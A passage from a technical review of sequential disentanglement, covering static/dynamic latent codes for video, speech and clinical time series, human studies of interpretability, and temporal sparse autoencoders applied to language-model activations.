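A direction of large variation need not correspond to one attribute. Suppose two coordinates, each with variance 1, store hair length and jaw width, and their correlation is −0.6 because people with wide jaws tend to have short hair in the data. The first principal component then changes both equally, in opposite directions, and accounts for 1.6 of the total variance of 2. If the correlation is zero, every direction has the same variance, so principal component analysis doesn't favor hair length over a mixture of the two. A direction that looks like "sex" may therefore combine several features that occur together in the training data. Such a direction can be a useful control for an animator, but it's a poor description of what a single feature does.

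The "latent exploration stage" of Barami and colleagues starts from a list of attributes instead, and looks for the coordinates that belong to each. It has two forms:

- The predictor-based form trains a classifier for each attribute, which predicts the label from the whole code. The coordinates the classifier relies on most are assigned to that attribute. This is fast but needs labels for the training clips.
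- The swap-based form exchanges a set of coordinates between two clips, decodes the results and asks a judge which attribute changed. Over many trials it favours small sets that change one attribute consistently. This is slow, because a code with 20 coordinates already has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples to try. The judge is a classifier trained on labels or a vision-language model.

The two forms can disagree, because a classifier may miss a second copy of an attribute or use a coordinate that the decoder doesn't use. For example, if the decoder averages two copies of the hair colour, swapping only the copy that the classifier picked gives a colour halfway between the old and the new one. Swapping pairs of coordinates would reveal both copies.

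Barami and colleagues used the predictor-based form for all their published scores. Using it instead of choosing the directions by hand for SKD on Sprites raised one score for controlling single attributes from 0.69 to 0.70 and another from 0.67 to 0.71, so its main benefit is saving labour. It also depends heavily on good labels. When a vision-language model supplied them, SSM-SKD's modularity on Sprites fell from 0.89 to 0.43, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

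### Scores on six data sets

Barami and colleagues compared six models on six data sets, each labelled for several factors. Three of the data sets were Sprites, 3D Shapes and Air Quality. Two more were made from dSprites, a collection of simple shapes. In the static version the shapes stay in place while they grow and rotate, and in the dynamic version they move around. The sixth, dMelodies-WAV, contains short melodies played on a synthesised violin, trumpet, saxophone or flute.

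Three of the models are general autoencoders adapted to sequences: a plain variational autoencoder (VAE); a β-VAE, which weights the KL penalty more heavily; and a sparse autoencoder, which has a larger code but keeps most of it inactive. MGP-VAE gives each factor its own prior over time. Each score below is the average of up to ten measures, and higher is better.

| Data set | Sparse autoencoder | VAE | β-VAE | MGP-VAE | SKD | SSM-SKD |
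|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprites | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| dSprites, static | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| dSprites, dynamic | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| dMelodies-WAV | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Air Quality | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

SSM-SKD is first or tied for first everywhere. Its lead is large on Sprites and static dSprites, but on 3D Shapes the plain VAE comes within 0.03 of it without any special treatment of time. The comparison somewhat favours SSM-SKD. Barami and colleagues chose each model's settings with labelled validation data, sampling about 100 combinations where there were that many, but the plain VAE had only 12.

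The scores are hard to compare across data sets, because Air Quality uses only three of the measures and the music data uses five. Some measures also have a chance level far above zero. The test that swaps single attributes keeps the part of the code for one attribute and replaces the rest. Its score is the average of how often the kept attribute survives and how close the others are to chance. A model whose pictures had nothing to do with the code would score 1 on the second part. On static dSprites, it would preserve an attribute 20 percent of the time by luck, so its overall score would be (0.20 + 1)/2 = 0.60. The plain VAE and the sparse autoencoder both score exactly 0.60 there, and their modularity is 0.00.

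The same calculation gives about 0.64 for the music. Four of the six models score 0.63 on that test and SSM-SKD scores 0.65, so none of them shows much control over single musical attributes. Barami and colleagues acknowledge that their swap scores are biased upwards. They suggest putting both parts on the same scale and averaging them differently.

Modularity, which is high if each part of the code encodes only one factor, is more informative. For SSM-SKD it is 0.92 on 3D Shapes, 0.89 on Sprites and 0.69 on static dSprites, but only 0.34 on dynamic dSprites, 0.13 on the music and 0.12 on Air Quality. The model's code has readable coordinates almost exclusively for static attributes in clean synthetic images.

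SKD's results show that the two-block tests reveal little about individual attributes. Averaged over the data sets, SKD has the best score of the six models for swapping the whole static or dynamic block (0.87) but the lowest modularity (0.14).

### Changing sex on VoxCeleb

Barami and colleagues also trained SSM-SKD on VoxCeleb, with frames of 64 × 64 pixels, and tried to swap only the sex of two people. The change is somewhat visible, but the pictures are blurry and the swap also disturbs the background. The published example shows only two clips. Barami and colleagues report similar problems with all existing methods.

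They blame the standard encoder and decoder designs and suggest diffusion models as a remedy. That would probably help with the blur, but it might not fix the background, which changed along with sex when the code for sex was swapped. The coordinates for the two must therefore overlap, and a better decoder might only draw the wrong background more sharply.

Real footage also makes it harder to draw up the list of attributes. For VoxCeleb, Barami and colleagues added some attributes by hand, such as age and glasses, to those the vision-language model proposed. Their final list includes shirt colour as a dynamic attribute, although people rarely change shirts during an interview. Changing light or a moving camera may have affected how the shirts looked, but someone who relied on this list would look for shirt colour in the wrong code.

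### Splitting a recording by frequency

A model can also start from parts that already have a physical meaning. DecVAE, the model in *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations*, first splits a signal into frequency bands. A single encoder then turns each band and the original signal into separate groups of latent variables. A contrastive loss pushes the groups for different bands apart while making them jointly resemble the group for the original signal. DecVAE has no decoder, so a user can inspect the groups but can't change one and listen to the result.

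Whether a group corresponds to an attribute depends on where that attribute is in the spectrum. The paper tests this with artificial vowels made from three formants, the peaks that the vocal tract produces in the spectrum. The vowel explains 76 and 81 percent of the variation in the two lower formants but only 8 percent in the third, which depends mainly on the speaker. DecVAE's groups follow the same pattern, since removing the group for the highest band lowered the speaker recognition score by 0.12 but the vowel recognition score by only 0.02.

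On real speech from TIMIT, a linear probe identified the speaker with a score of 0.34 from the highest band and at most 0.14 from any other group, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Phonemes, the individual speech sounds, scored only 0.07 even with all the groups together. A third test used artificial signals with two factors, a delay and an overall gain, that affect the whole spectrum. There, the groups for the bands were no more selective than random groupings of the same numbers. So the bands help when there is good reason to believe that the attributes occupy different frequencies.

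Large speech models also do better on some of the same measures without any such design. On TIMIT, DecVAE has a disentanglement score of 0.26, while wav2vec2, a network pretrained on 960 hours of speech, scores 0.46 after principal component analysis reduces its output to the same size. DecVAE's clearest advantage is robustness, meaning that its dimensions for one factor change less when other factors change.

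The paper also shows how naming directions with a classifier can go wrong. In recordings of people with the motor neurone disease ALS, a classifier predicted the stage of the disease from DecVAE's codes with an accuracy of up to 86 percent. But each patient was at a single stage, and the same patients appeared in the training and test data. With new patients, the accuracy of every model fell to between 27 and 34 percent, no better than always guessing the most common stage. The classifier had learned to recognise individual patients, so a predictor-based search would have wrongly labelled the same coordinates "disease stage", and the accuracy would not have revealed the mistake. When an attribute is constant for each person, the test data should therefore include only people who are absent from the training data.

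### Dividing the motion

Most of this work concerns the static code. For the dynamic side, Song, Keller and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning from Sparse Transformation Analysis*, describe how one latent vector z moves instead of storing motion in separate dynamic codes:

z_t = z_{t−1} + Σ_k g_k v_k(z_{t−1})

Each v_k is a learned flow field, which gives a direction of movement at every point of the latent space. One field might rotate an object and another enlarge it. The number g_k sets the speed of movement along field k, and its prior makes it zero most of the time, with only occasional switches. This is the same kind of assumption as in the theorem of Klindt and colleagues, where sparse changes determine the coordinates. The assumption suits videos in which one thing changes at a time better than videos of a person talking, nodding and blinking at once.

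Song and colleagues train the model without labels and report that different fields learn different transformations, in moving digits and in videos of robot arms and city driving. Users can apply a field to a new picture and choose how fast it transforms the picture. As with principal components, someone still has to watch what a field does before naming it.

Two papers from 2026 divide motion into parts chosen in advance, and both need some labels. *Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos* (2026) separates camera movement from movement in the scene. One stage of the model predicts the change due to the camera, and another adds the rest. For most clips, the loss covers only the final prediction, which alone would let the two stages divide the change between them in any way. Some clips are therefore labeled as having a still scene or a still camera. The camera stage has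 to explain the whole change when the scene is still, and leave the image's features unchanged when the camera is still.

*Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (2026) separates the shared background, an agent's own motion and its partner's motion in scenes where two agents move. The model first encodes what the recordings of a scene have in common and subtracts it from the visual features, then passes the remainder to one encoder for each agent. Training compares recordings in which one agent moves in the same way while the other moves differently, and also uses labels for positions and displacements. After training, the model needs only a single observation. Collecting such matched recordings is feasible in a simulator or a robotics laboratory, but much harder with videos from the internet.

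## How much the split helps people inspect, control and predict

Papers on sequential disentanglement often claim that a split representation is easier to understand, gives control over the output and helps with later tasks such as prediction. Each of these can be true without the others. An animator can replace the static code s and get a new face without knowing what any coordinate of s represents, and a hospital could predict deaths accurately from codes that nobody can interpret. Many tests measure control, some measure prediction, and hardly any measure whether people understand the representation.

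### Testing understanding with people

The most direct evidence comes from research that did not involve sequences. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed people two pictures and gave them sliders that controlled one of them, with one slider for each coordinate of a code. Participants had to move the sliders until that picture agreed with the other by at least 90 percent, and could skip a question after 30 seconds. People who understand what the sliders do should succeed more often.

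The study used dSprites and a set of time series called Sinelines, in which each series is the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. For each data set, it tested three models with five sliders each: an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and a model built from the five true factors. Fifteen people per data set, recruited on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, tried all three models. The disentanglement score in the table runs from 0 to 1.

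| Model | dSprites: score | dSprites: questions solved | Sinelines: score | Sinelines: questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 0.21 | 34% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% | 0.40 | 63% |
| True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 1.00 | 83% |

People clearly did better with the true factors than with the autoencoder. But those factors were not learned from unlabelled data, so the result shows only that people can use a well-disentangled code if they have one.

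A test on handwritten digits compared learned models, with 15 people for each and a lower target of 75 percent agreement. One model, β-TCVAE, trains without labels and penalises dependence between coordinates. Participants solved 38 percent of the questions with the autoencoder, 62 percent with β-TCVAE, and 73 percent with a version that also learned from digit labels. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they required a p-value below 0.00011. None of these differences in solved questions meets that standard. For the model with digit labels, the difference in how far the picture was from the target over time does meet it, but the advantage of β-TCVAE is only suggestive.

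The digit study excluded anyone who solved none of the seven questions, which probably made the worst models look better than they were. With ten sliders, 88 percent of participants remained for the model with digit labels but only 42 percent for the autoencoder.

More sliders also made the codes harder to understand. In a smaller study, students thought aloud while using the sliders and then rated how well they understood them. For the model with digit labels, the average rating was 3.6 out of 5 with five sliders and 2.4 with ten. DiffSDA's static code for VoxCeleb has 512 coordinates. Ross and colleagues suspect that even 100 would exceed people's working memory, unless only a few matter at a time.

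None of these models has separate static and dynamic codes. Even in Sinelines, all five factors (such as the slope of the line and the frequency of the wave) stay constant throughout a series, so dynamic codes would have nothing to store. There appears to be no comparable study of a static/dynamic model, and so no direct evidence that the split helps people understand a representation. One could run such a study by telling participants that s will come from another clip, asking which properties will change, and then showing them the result. A control group would do the same with a model whose codes leak badly.

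A convincing row of pictures in which one coordinate rises from low to high is weak evidence that anyone understands the code. Papers often show such rows, as Zisling and colleagues did for the principal components of DiffSDA. Ross and colleagues also showed participants either rows like these or groups of examples, and asked whether a hidden coordinate of a new picture was low, medium or high. Participants were not reliably more accurate with good models than with bad ones. On Sinelines, people who saw groups of examples were right 81 percent of the time with the autoencoder and 65 percent with the true factors. Those who thought aloud said they had matched pictures by eye without working out what the coordinate meant.

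### What a cluster plot can show

Researchers working with sensor data usually illustrate the split by plotting the codes. In *Decoupling Local and Global Representations of Time Series*, Tonekaboni, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a model with a static and a dynamic part, which they call global and local. They plotted the static codes of Beijing air-quality recordings with t-SNE, which places similar codes close together in two dimensions. Recordings from the warmer months formed one region, and those from autumn and winter formed another.

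The plot shows that s contains information about the season. As a more precise measure, a classifier predicted the right month from s 58 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for guessing. Neither result shows that a person could read the coordinates. Rotating all the static codes preserves the distances between them, so t-SNE cannot distinguish a readable code from a thoroughly mixed one. The plot also doesn't show whether the dynamic codes contain the month. And since pollution itself varies with the season, the raw readings might form similar clusters. All of this also applies to plots that colour the days by rainfall.

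A plot over time can be more useful. Tonekaboni and colleagues plotted a patient's dynamic codes as stacked coloured bands, next to a record of when the patient was on a ventilator. They could see patterns in the codes that indicated ventilation, although the model had never received that record. A doctor might notice such a pattern without help, but would need the ventilator record to know what it meant. To show that the codes are useful for inspection, researchers would have to hide the record and ask doctors to interpret the codes of new patients.

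### Control without understanding

Li and Mandt's voice conversions and the face swaps made with DiffSDA show that the decoder uses each code roughly as intended, though the swapped faces often lose the person's identity. A user can make these swaps knowing only that s contains the person. If s also contains the background or the lighting, the user may not notice until one of them changes unexpectedly.

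People can sometimes control a code they don't understand. In the study by Ross and colleagues, many students gave up on working out what the autoencoder's sliders did. Instead, they moved one slider at a time and watched whether the agreement rose. This was slow but sometimes worked, and one student found it so undemanding that they could have held a conversation while doing it.

For time series, the clearest demonstration of control uses artificial data. Tonekaboni and colleagues generated 500 series, each with a trend, a wave and some noise. There were two classes of trend, which differed in slope and height, and two classes of wave, which differed in frequency. The model used one number for s and one for each dynamic code. In the published examples, changing s altered the trend but not the frequency, and changing the dynamic codes altered the frequency. This is the intended behaviour,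 though each code had to distinguish only two cases.

One suggested use of such a model is to show how a treatment would proceed in different patients. That would take much more than control over what the model generates. Suppose doctors gave a drug mainly to young patients, and we combine the dynamic codes of a treated young patient with the static code of an old one. The decoder was trained on hardly any examples of old patients taking the drug. It will still produce a record that may look realistic, but that record is not a prediction of what the drug would do. No swap test can check it, because nobody has observed the same illness in both patients.

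Swapping a voice or face also lets people impersonate someone from a short recording, and the risk grows as the results become more realistic.

### Predicting from the codes

The model of Tonekaboni and colleagues has one dynamic code for each window of four measurements in the hospital data, or for each day in the air-quality data. The prior for these codes is a Gaussian process, a distribution over curves in which values at nearby times tend to be similar. To prevent static information from ending up in the dynamic codes, training keeps a patient's dynamic codes, draws a random static code s* from the prior and decodes the two into a new record x*. The encoder then reads x*, and the loss penalises the ratio

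q(s | x*) / q(s* | x*)

where s is the patient's original static code. If x* still resembles the original patient, the ratio is large. A model with a collapsed static code can't make it small, because s* has no effect on x*.

To predict whether a patient will die in hospital, a recurrent network processes the dynamic codes, and a final layer combines its last state with s. The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5. The table also includes predictions of the oil temperature in an electrical transformer, the type of intensive care unit and the month. For the last two, the static/dynamic models use only s. GP-VAE is a variational autoencoder with a Gaussian process prior but no static code.

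| Model | Death (AUROC) | Type of unit (accuracy) | Month (accuracy) | Oil temperature (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.564 | 34.7% | 27.2% | 13.66 |
| GP-VAE | 0.699 | 42.5% | 36.7% | 14.98 |
| C-DSVAE | 0.565 | 32.5% | 47.1% | 12.53 |
| Local/global model | 0.752 | 47.0% | 57.9% | 12.27 |
| SPYL | 0.764 | – | – | 12.22 |
| Single-frame model | 0.858 | 56.9% | 65.9% | 11.21 |
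| DiffSDA | 0.87 | 64.6% | 69.2% | 9.89 |
| Supervised, raw readings | 0.802 | 62.0% | 62.4% | 10.19 |

SPYL's two accuracies are missing because the published ones are doubtful. Zisling and colleagues list the same figures for SPYL, including the standard deviations, that Tonekaboni and colleagues had published for their own local/global model. Two rows were probably swapped at some point.

The single-frame model and DiffSDA predict deaths better than the network trained directly on the readings, even though their encoders were trained without the outcome. But the supervised score of 0.802 has a standard deviation of 0.043, so even DiffSDA's lead is only about one and a half standard deviations. The supervised score also comes from the 2022 paper, and later papers have reused it. A supervised network tuned as much as DiffSDA would be a stronger baseline.

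The raw readings did better in several other cases. The supervised network beat the single-frame model on the type of unit and on oil temperature. DiffSDA beat the supervised network on oil temperature, but only by about as much as results vary between runs. The 2022 paper also tested average daily rainfall, and reported an error of 0.079 for the supervised network and between 1.81 and 1.84 for every learned code. That gap is suspiciously large, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the error is absolute or squared. Still, the learned codes did about equally badly with or without a static part. Zisling and colleagues do not report the rainfall task.

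When forecasting two days of air quality, the local/global model had a squared error of 0.61, compared with 0.74 for GP-VAE. When forecasting a hospital patient's next eight measurements, its error was 1.18 and GP-VAE's was 1.20, which is a tie given the variation between runs.

### Separation or simply a better encoder

The accuracies for unit type and month don't measure leakage, and they depend partly on the size of the static code, s. DiffSDA's static code has 24 numbers for the hospital data and 16 for air quality, while the local/global model's has 8 for each.

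The models without a static code were also at a disadvantage, because their classifier received the code of only one randomly chosen window, which covers four hospital measurements or a single day of pollution data. A static code can summarise a much longer stretch, so part of its advantage may come from using more data. Averaging an ordinary autoencoder's codes over all the windows would be a fairer baseline.

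Having a split is not enough for good predictions. C-DSVAE has one and predicts deaths no better than a plain variational autoencoder, although the version tested lacked the augmentations. The local/global model and DiffSDA both have a split and compress up to 80 measurements of ten quantities into codes of similar size (168 and 184 numbers), but they score 0.752 and 0.87 at predicting deaths. DiffSDA may separate the factors better, or its encoder may keep more of the relevant information. Nobody has published leakage figures for these hospital codes that would show which explanation is right.

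The closest thing to a controlled comparison is removing the extra loss from the local/global model. This lowered the AUROC from 0.752 to 0.672, but it probably also made the static code collapse. The static code then identified the type of unit with an accuracy of 32.54 percent and a standard deviation of zero, exactly like C-DSVAE, as one would expect if the classifier always chose the most common type. Without a working static code, the model is essentially a GP-VAE, and a GP-VAE with dynamic codes of the same size scored 0.662. The extra loss therefore put information into the static code as well as discouraging overlap, and we can't tell which of these effects improved the predictions.

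Compression alone can also help when there are few labelled examples. The air-quality data cover 12 sites for 48 months, or 576 site-months, and each recording in DiffSDA's version contains 6,720 numbers. A network trained directly on so few long recordings can easily overfit. A classifier with 16 inputs is much less prone to overfitting, whether or not those inputs are disentangled.

These recordings also resemble one another because all the sites are in Beijing and share much of their weather. If the recordings were split randomly into training and test data, a test recording from January 2015 would usually have similar recordings from the same month in the training data. The classifier could then recognise that particular January without learning what Januaries have in common. Holding out whole years for testing would prevent this.

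Repeating DiffSDA's VoxCeleb ablation on hospital data could show whether separation matters for prediction. Training with larger dynamic codes, or with a separate static code s at every step, should increase leakage. If probes confirmed this and the predictions stayed equally good, separation would not be the reason for DiffSDA's high scores.

### Which later tasks should benefit

Mixing two codes with an invertible function loses no information, so a sufficiently flexible predictor with unlimited data would do equally well with separate or mixed codes. Separating them can help prediction only when data are scarce, the predictor is simple or conditions change after training. For example, suppose a code has 20 coordinates and only hair colour matters for the task. If one coordinate contains hair colour, the predictor can learn to ignore the other 19. If hair colour is spread over all 20,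 the predictor has to estimate 20 weights, which takes more examples.

The evidence on whether disentanglement helps prediction comes from still images. Locatello and colleagues compared their models' disentanglement scores with performance on later prediction tasks. On dSprites, nearly all the scores rose with performance. They did so to some degree on Shapes3D, but not on the other data sets. Even where the two rose together, the scores may partly measure how much information a code contains, which would help prediction with or without disentanglement. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), found no overall link between disentanglement and a reduction in the number of examples needed to learn the tasks.

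In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained 3,600 reasoning models on the codes of 360 disentanglement models to solve visual puzzles, in which a grid of pictures follows a hidden rule and the model has to choose the missing picture. Reasoning models given more disentangled codes learned faster and from fewer examples. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment on Shapes3D with codes from a model trained under weak supervision, and again found a benefit only when examples were few. This would be expected if mixing makes information harder to extract without destroying it.

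The two sets of results may differ because the tasks differ. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) argues that tasks which explicitly rely on the structure of the factors are likely to benefit more. A rule such as "the colour stays the same along each row" is easy to find if colour has its own coordinates. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* also lists fairness and robotics among the areas where researchers have found disentanglement useful. Locatello and colleagues are more cautious about earlier successes of this kind, because it's unclear whether disentanglement caused them.

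By this reasoning, splitting a sequence into static and dynamic codes is more likely to help with tasks that need one block and should ignore the other. With only the dynamic codes, which leave out much of the background noise, Hsu and colleagues' speech recogniser made less than half as many errors as with ordinary audio features. The split itself probably helped, although the encoder had also trained on degraded recordings. By contrast, predicting a death draws on both the patient's general condition and the course of the illness, so there is less reason to expect storing them separately to help.

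Separate codes should also help a model produce new combinations of familiar factors, but common swap tests provide little evidence of this. Every person in MUG shows all six expressions, so a swap between two training clips often produces a combination the model has already seen. A stricter test would be to remove ten people's smiling clips before training, then give those people a smile from someone else. For hospital data, one could train a predictor on patients from cardiac units and test it on surgical patients, once with the dynamic codes alone and once with both codes. If the dynamic codes are free of static information, the predictor that uses only them should lose less accuracy.

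## Applying the idea to the activations of language models

In the work described so far, the sequence was a recording, and the codes had to be good enough to rebuild or alter it. Researchers now use the same idea to interpret trained language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer turns every token into a vector of numbers called an activation. In Gemma2-2b, a small model with about two billion parameters, an activation has 2,304 numbers. The activations of successive tokens form the sequence x_1, ..., x_T, and researchers want to know what information they contain.

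A video frame shows one moment, but a language model computes each activation from the current token and all the tokens before it. The activation for "the" in a biology textbook can therefore contain information about biology. However, nothing in a text has to stay constant, because the writer can change the subject at any point.

### Sparse autoencoders and their features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero:

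f(x_t) = σ(W_enc x_t + b_enc)

x̂_t = W_dec f(x_t) + b_dec

The function σ sets all but the largest positive values to zero. A typical SAE for a small model has about 16,000 features, of which about 20 are active for any one token. Each active feature adds a fixed direction, its column of W_dec, to the reconstruction x̂_t. To find out what a feature means, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model to describe what the texts have in common. They then score the description by how accurately a language model can use it to predict which other texts activate the feature.

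Many SAE features track single tokens. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) lists more than fifty features for the word "the" in one public SAE. Bhalla and colleagues think this happens because an ordinary SAE treats every token separately, not because language models represent little more than the surface of a text. Shuffling all the token activations in the SAE's training data would not change its loss.

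### Temporal Sparse Autoencoders

The temporal SAE (T-SAE) is based on two assumptions. The first is that an activation combines two kinds of variables. High-level variables, such as the topic and the writer's intent, are nearly the same for every token in a passage. Low-level variables, such as whether a word is a plural noun, change from token to token. The second assumption is that the high-level variables alone approximately determine the activation, and the low-level variables supply the rest.

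The T-SAE reserves the first 20 percent of its features for high-level information and leaves the other 80 percent for low-level information. Two terms of the loss measure reconstruction:

L_H = ‖x_t − (W_high f_high(x_t) + b_dec)‖²

L_L = ‖x_t − (W_dec f(x_t) + b_dec)‖²

The first term trains the high-level features to reconstruct the activation on their own, and the second trains all the features to reconstruct it together. The Matryoshka SAE also has these two terms, so it is the natural baseline.

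The third term is a contrastive loss, of the same general kind as the one in C-DSVAE. A batch contains N pairs of neighbouring tokens. Let z_i be the high-level features of the later token in pair i and z'_i those of the earlier one. With c_ij for the cosine of the angle between z_i and z'_j, the loss is

L_contr = −(1/N) Σ_i log( exp(c_ii) / Σ_j exp(c_ij) ) − (1/N) Σ_i log( exp(c_ii) / Σ_j exp(c_ji) )

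The first half compares each later token with all the earlier ones, and the second half compares each earlier token with all the later ones. The total loss is L_H + L_L + L_contr.

Take a batch of two pairs, one from a biology text and one from a contract, and suppose there are only two high-level features, "biology" and "law":

| Pair | Earlier token | Later token |
|---|---|---|
| 1, biology text | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |
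| 2, contract | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |

The cosine is 0.89 within each pair and 0.45 between a later token and the earlier token of the other pair, so every fraction in the formula is e^0.89/(e^0.89 + e^0.45) = 0.61. Each half of the loss is −ln 0.61 = 0.49, and the total is 0.99. If training removes the stray "law" from the biology text and the stray "biology" from the contract, the cosines become 1 and 0 and the loss falls to 0.63. If the features become identical for every token, every fraction is ½ and the loss rises to 1.39. So keeping features stable within a text lowers the loss only if they also differ between texts.

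The loss treats two biology texts in one batch as different and pushes them apart, which is the same weakness as the random choice of a second clip in S3VAE. More seriously, no term keeps the two kinds of information separate. L_H rewards the high-level features for encoding anything that helps reconstruct the current token, including its part of speech. No term penalizes the low-level features for changing slowly, so they can also store the topic.

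### Probing for topic, context and grammar

Bhalla and colleagues trained T-SAEs on Gemma2-2b and Pythia-160m. They then used exam questions from the MMLU benchmark to test what the features contain. For each token, probes predicted the subject of its question ("semantics"), which question it came from ("context") and its part of speech ("syntax"). The T-SAE clearly did better than ordinary SAEs on semantics and context, with little or no loss on syntax. The pattern was the same on Wikipedia and a collection of web pages.

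Reconstruction quality hardly dropped. The table also shows how abruptly features change between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation. Lower values mean smoother features.

| Model and method | Variance explained | Abruptness, high-level | Abruptness, low-level | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, T-SAE | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Pythia, Matryoshka SAE | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
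| Gemma, T-SAE | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Gemma, Matryoshka SAE | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.83 |

Across all features, the T-SAE is about as smooth as the Matryoshka SAE (0.12 for both on Pythia, 0.13 and 0.14 on Gemma). The contrastive loss therefore mostly sorts features into a smoother and a rougher group. The description scores did not improve either, although better descriptions were much of the motivation.

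Bhalla and colleagues also tested versions of the T-SAE on Pythia that each changed one part of the method. The next table shows how each change affected the accuracy of five-feature probes, compared with the standard T-SAE.

| Change | Semantics | Context | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random earlier token, fewer than 25 back | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Half of the features high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
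| 10 percent of the features high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Penalise the squared difference between neighbours instead | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

The last row shows that pulling neighbours together is not enough without also pushing different texts apart. In the first two rows, comparing tokens that are further apart makes the question easier to recognise but the part of speech harder, so the researcher's choice of distance partly decides what the features will describe.

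Bhalla and colleagues probed the two groups separately and found more information about subject and question in the high-level features than in the low-level ones. But syntax was spread equally over both groups, which they attribute to the reconstruction terms. By the standards for static and dynamic codes, that much syntax in the high-level group is heavy leakage in one direction. The separation is still better than in the Matryoshka SAE, whose smaller group held nearly everything the probes could find.

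### Safety data and steering

To show a practical use, Bhalla and colleagues analysed a data set that Anthropic published for training harmless assistants. Each entry contains two replies to a request, one chosen and one rejected by a human rater. They looked for features that were more active in the rejected replies. Some were expected, such as "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions". Others seemed irrelevant, such as "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases".

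These puzzling features pointed to a flaw in the data. Raters often had to choose between a harmful reply and a useless one, and they usually preferred the useless one, which tended to be short. In the first 1,000 entries, rejected replies averaged 49.2 tokens and chosen ones 37.8. A model trained on these choices could learn to prefer short, unhelpful answers. A word count would also have revealed the difference in length, but only if someone had thought to check it. The list of features still needed a lot of interpretation. Its top entry was "varied text concepts", and the first fifteen also included "the word the" and "phone numbers".

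The second use is steering, which means increasing a feature's activation while the model writes. Bhalla and colleagues steered Gemma2-2b with 30 features, and another language model graded the text for coherence and for whether it contained the intended concept. The T-SAE combined these two qualities better than either of the Matryoshka SAEs it was compared with. At high strengths, the Matryoshka features often made the model repeat one token, while a T-SAE feature for medical case reports still produced a readable case report. However, each SAE's text was graded against that SAE's own feature descriptions, and one Matryoshka SAE's descriptions were much more specific, which made them harder to match.

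Bhalla and colleagues credit the high-level features for this success. But if their published list numbers the high-level features first, as their description does, seven of the listed features are low-level. These seven include "vaccines" and "metastasis and related disease concepts", which are about meaning. One of the high-level features is described as "words related to Colorado or colon", which suggests that it responds to spelling.

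### Splitting off what the context predicts

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) criticize ordinary SAEs on similar grounds but split the activation differently. They found that a combination of the activations at 500 earlier tokens in the same text accounts for up to 80 percent of the variance in a token's activation. This contradicts the assumption, implicit in an ordinary SAE's loss, that features at different tokens are independent.

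Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, writes each activation as a predictable part plus a novel part, x_t ≈ D z_p + D z_n, where the columns of D are feature directions. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder turns the current and earlier activations into codes.
2. An attention layer compares the current code with the earlier ones and gives each earlier one a weight. The weighted average is the predictable code z_p.
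3. An ordinary sparse encoder processes the remainder, x_t − D z_p, and returns the novel code z_n.

Suppose the codes of two earlier tokens are (4, 0) and (0, 2), and the attention layer gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The predictable code is then (3, 0.5). If D leaves codes unchanged and the activation is (3, 1.5), the remainder is (0, 1). Training minimises the reconstruction error of the two parts together and keeps only z_n sparse.

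"Predictable" has an unusual meaning here, because the current token helps determine the weights. After a text about both rivers and money, the word "loan" can shift the weights toward the earlier tokens about money. A true forecast would have to set the weights before "loan" appears. The predictable part is therefore whatever the method can express using earlier tokens, and it may include information that nobody could have predicted.

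On web text, the method explained 79 percent of the variance, the same as a good ordinary SAE. The predictable part made up about 80 percent of the reconstruction by size but explained only 17 percent of the variance by itself, compared with 66 percent for the novel part. The predictable part thus seems to be large but change little, while the novel part follows the changes from token to token.

### Garden paths and event boundaries

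A garden-path sentence misleads the reader at first. In "The old man the boat", "man" looks like a noun until the end of the sentence shows it is the verb. Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". For each sentence they averaged the codes over the subject, the verb and the object, and compared the averages. With ordinary SAEs and with the novel code, the similarities differed greatly between the two kinds of sentence. With the predictable code, the similarities were almost the same for both kinds, and clustering the words by this code grouped them by the correct reading.

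This is weaker evidence than it seems. The language model reads from left to right, so its activation for "man" can't depend on "the boat". Lubana and colleagues argue that the activation has to allow for both readings. But a code that changes little between neighbouring words would also give similar results for both kinds of sentence, even if it contained no information about grammar.

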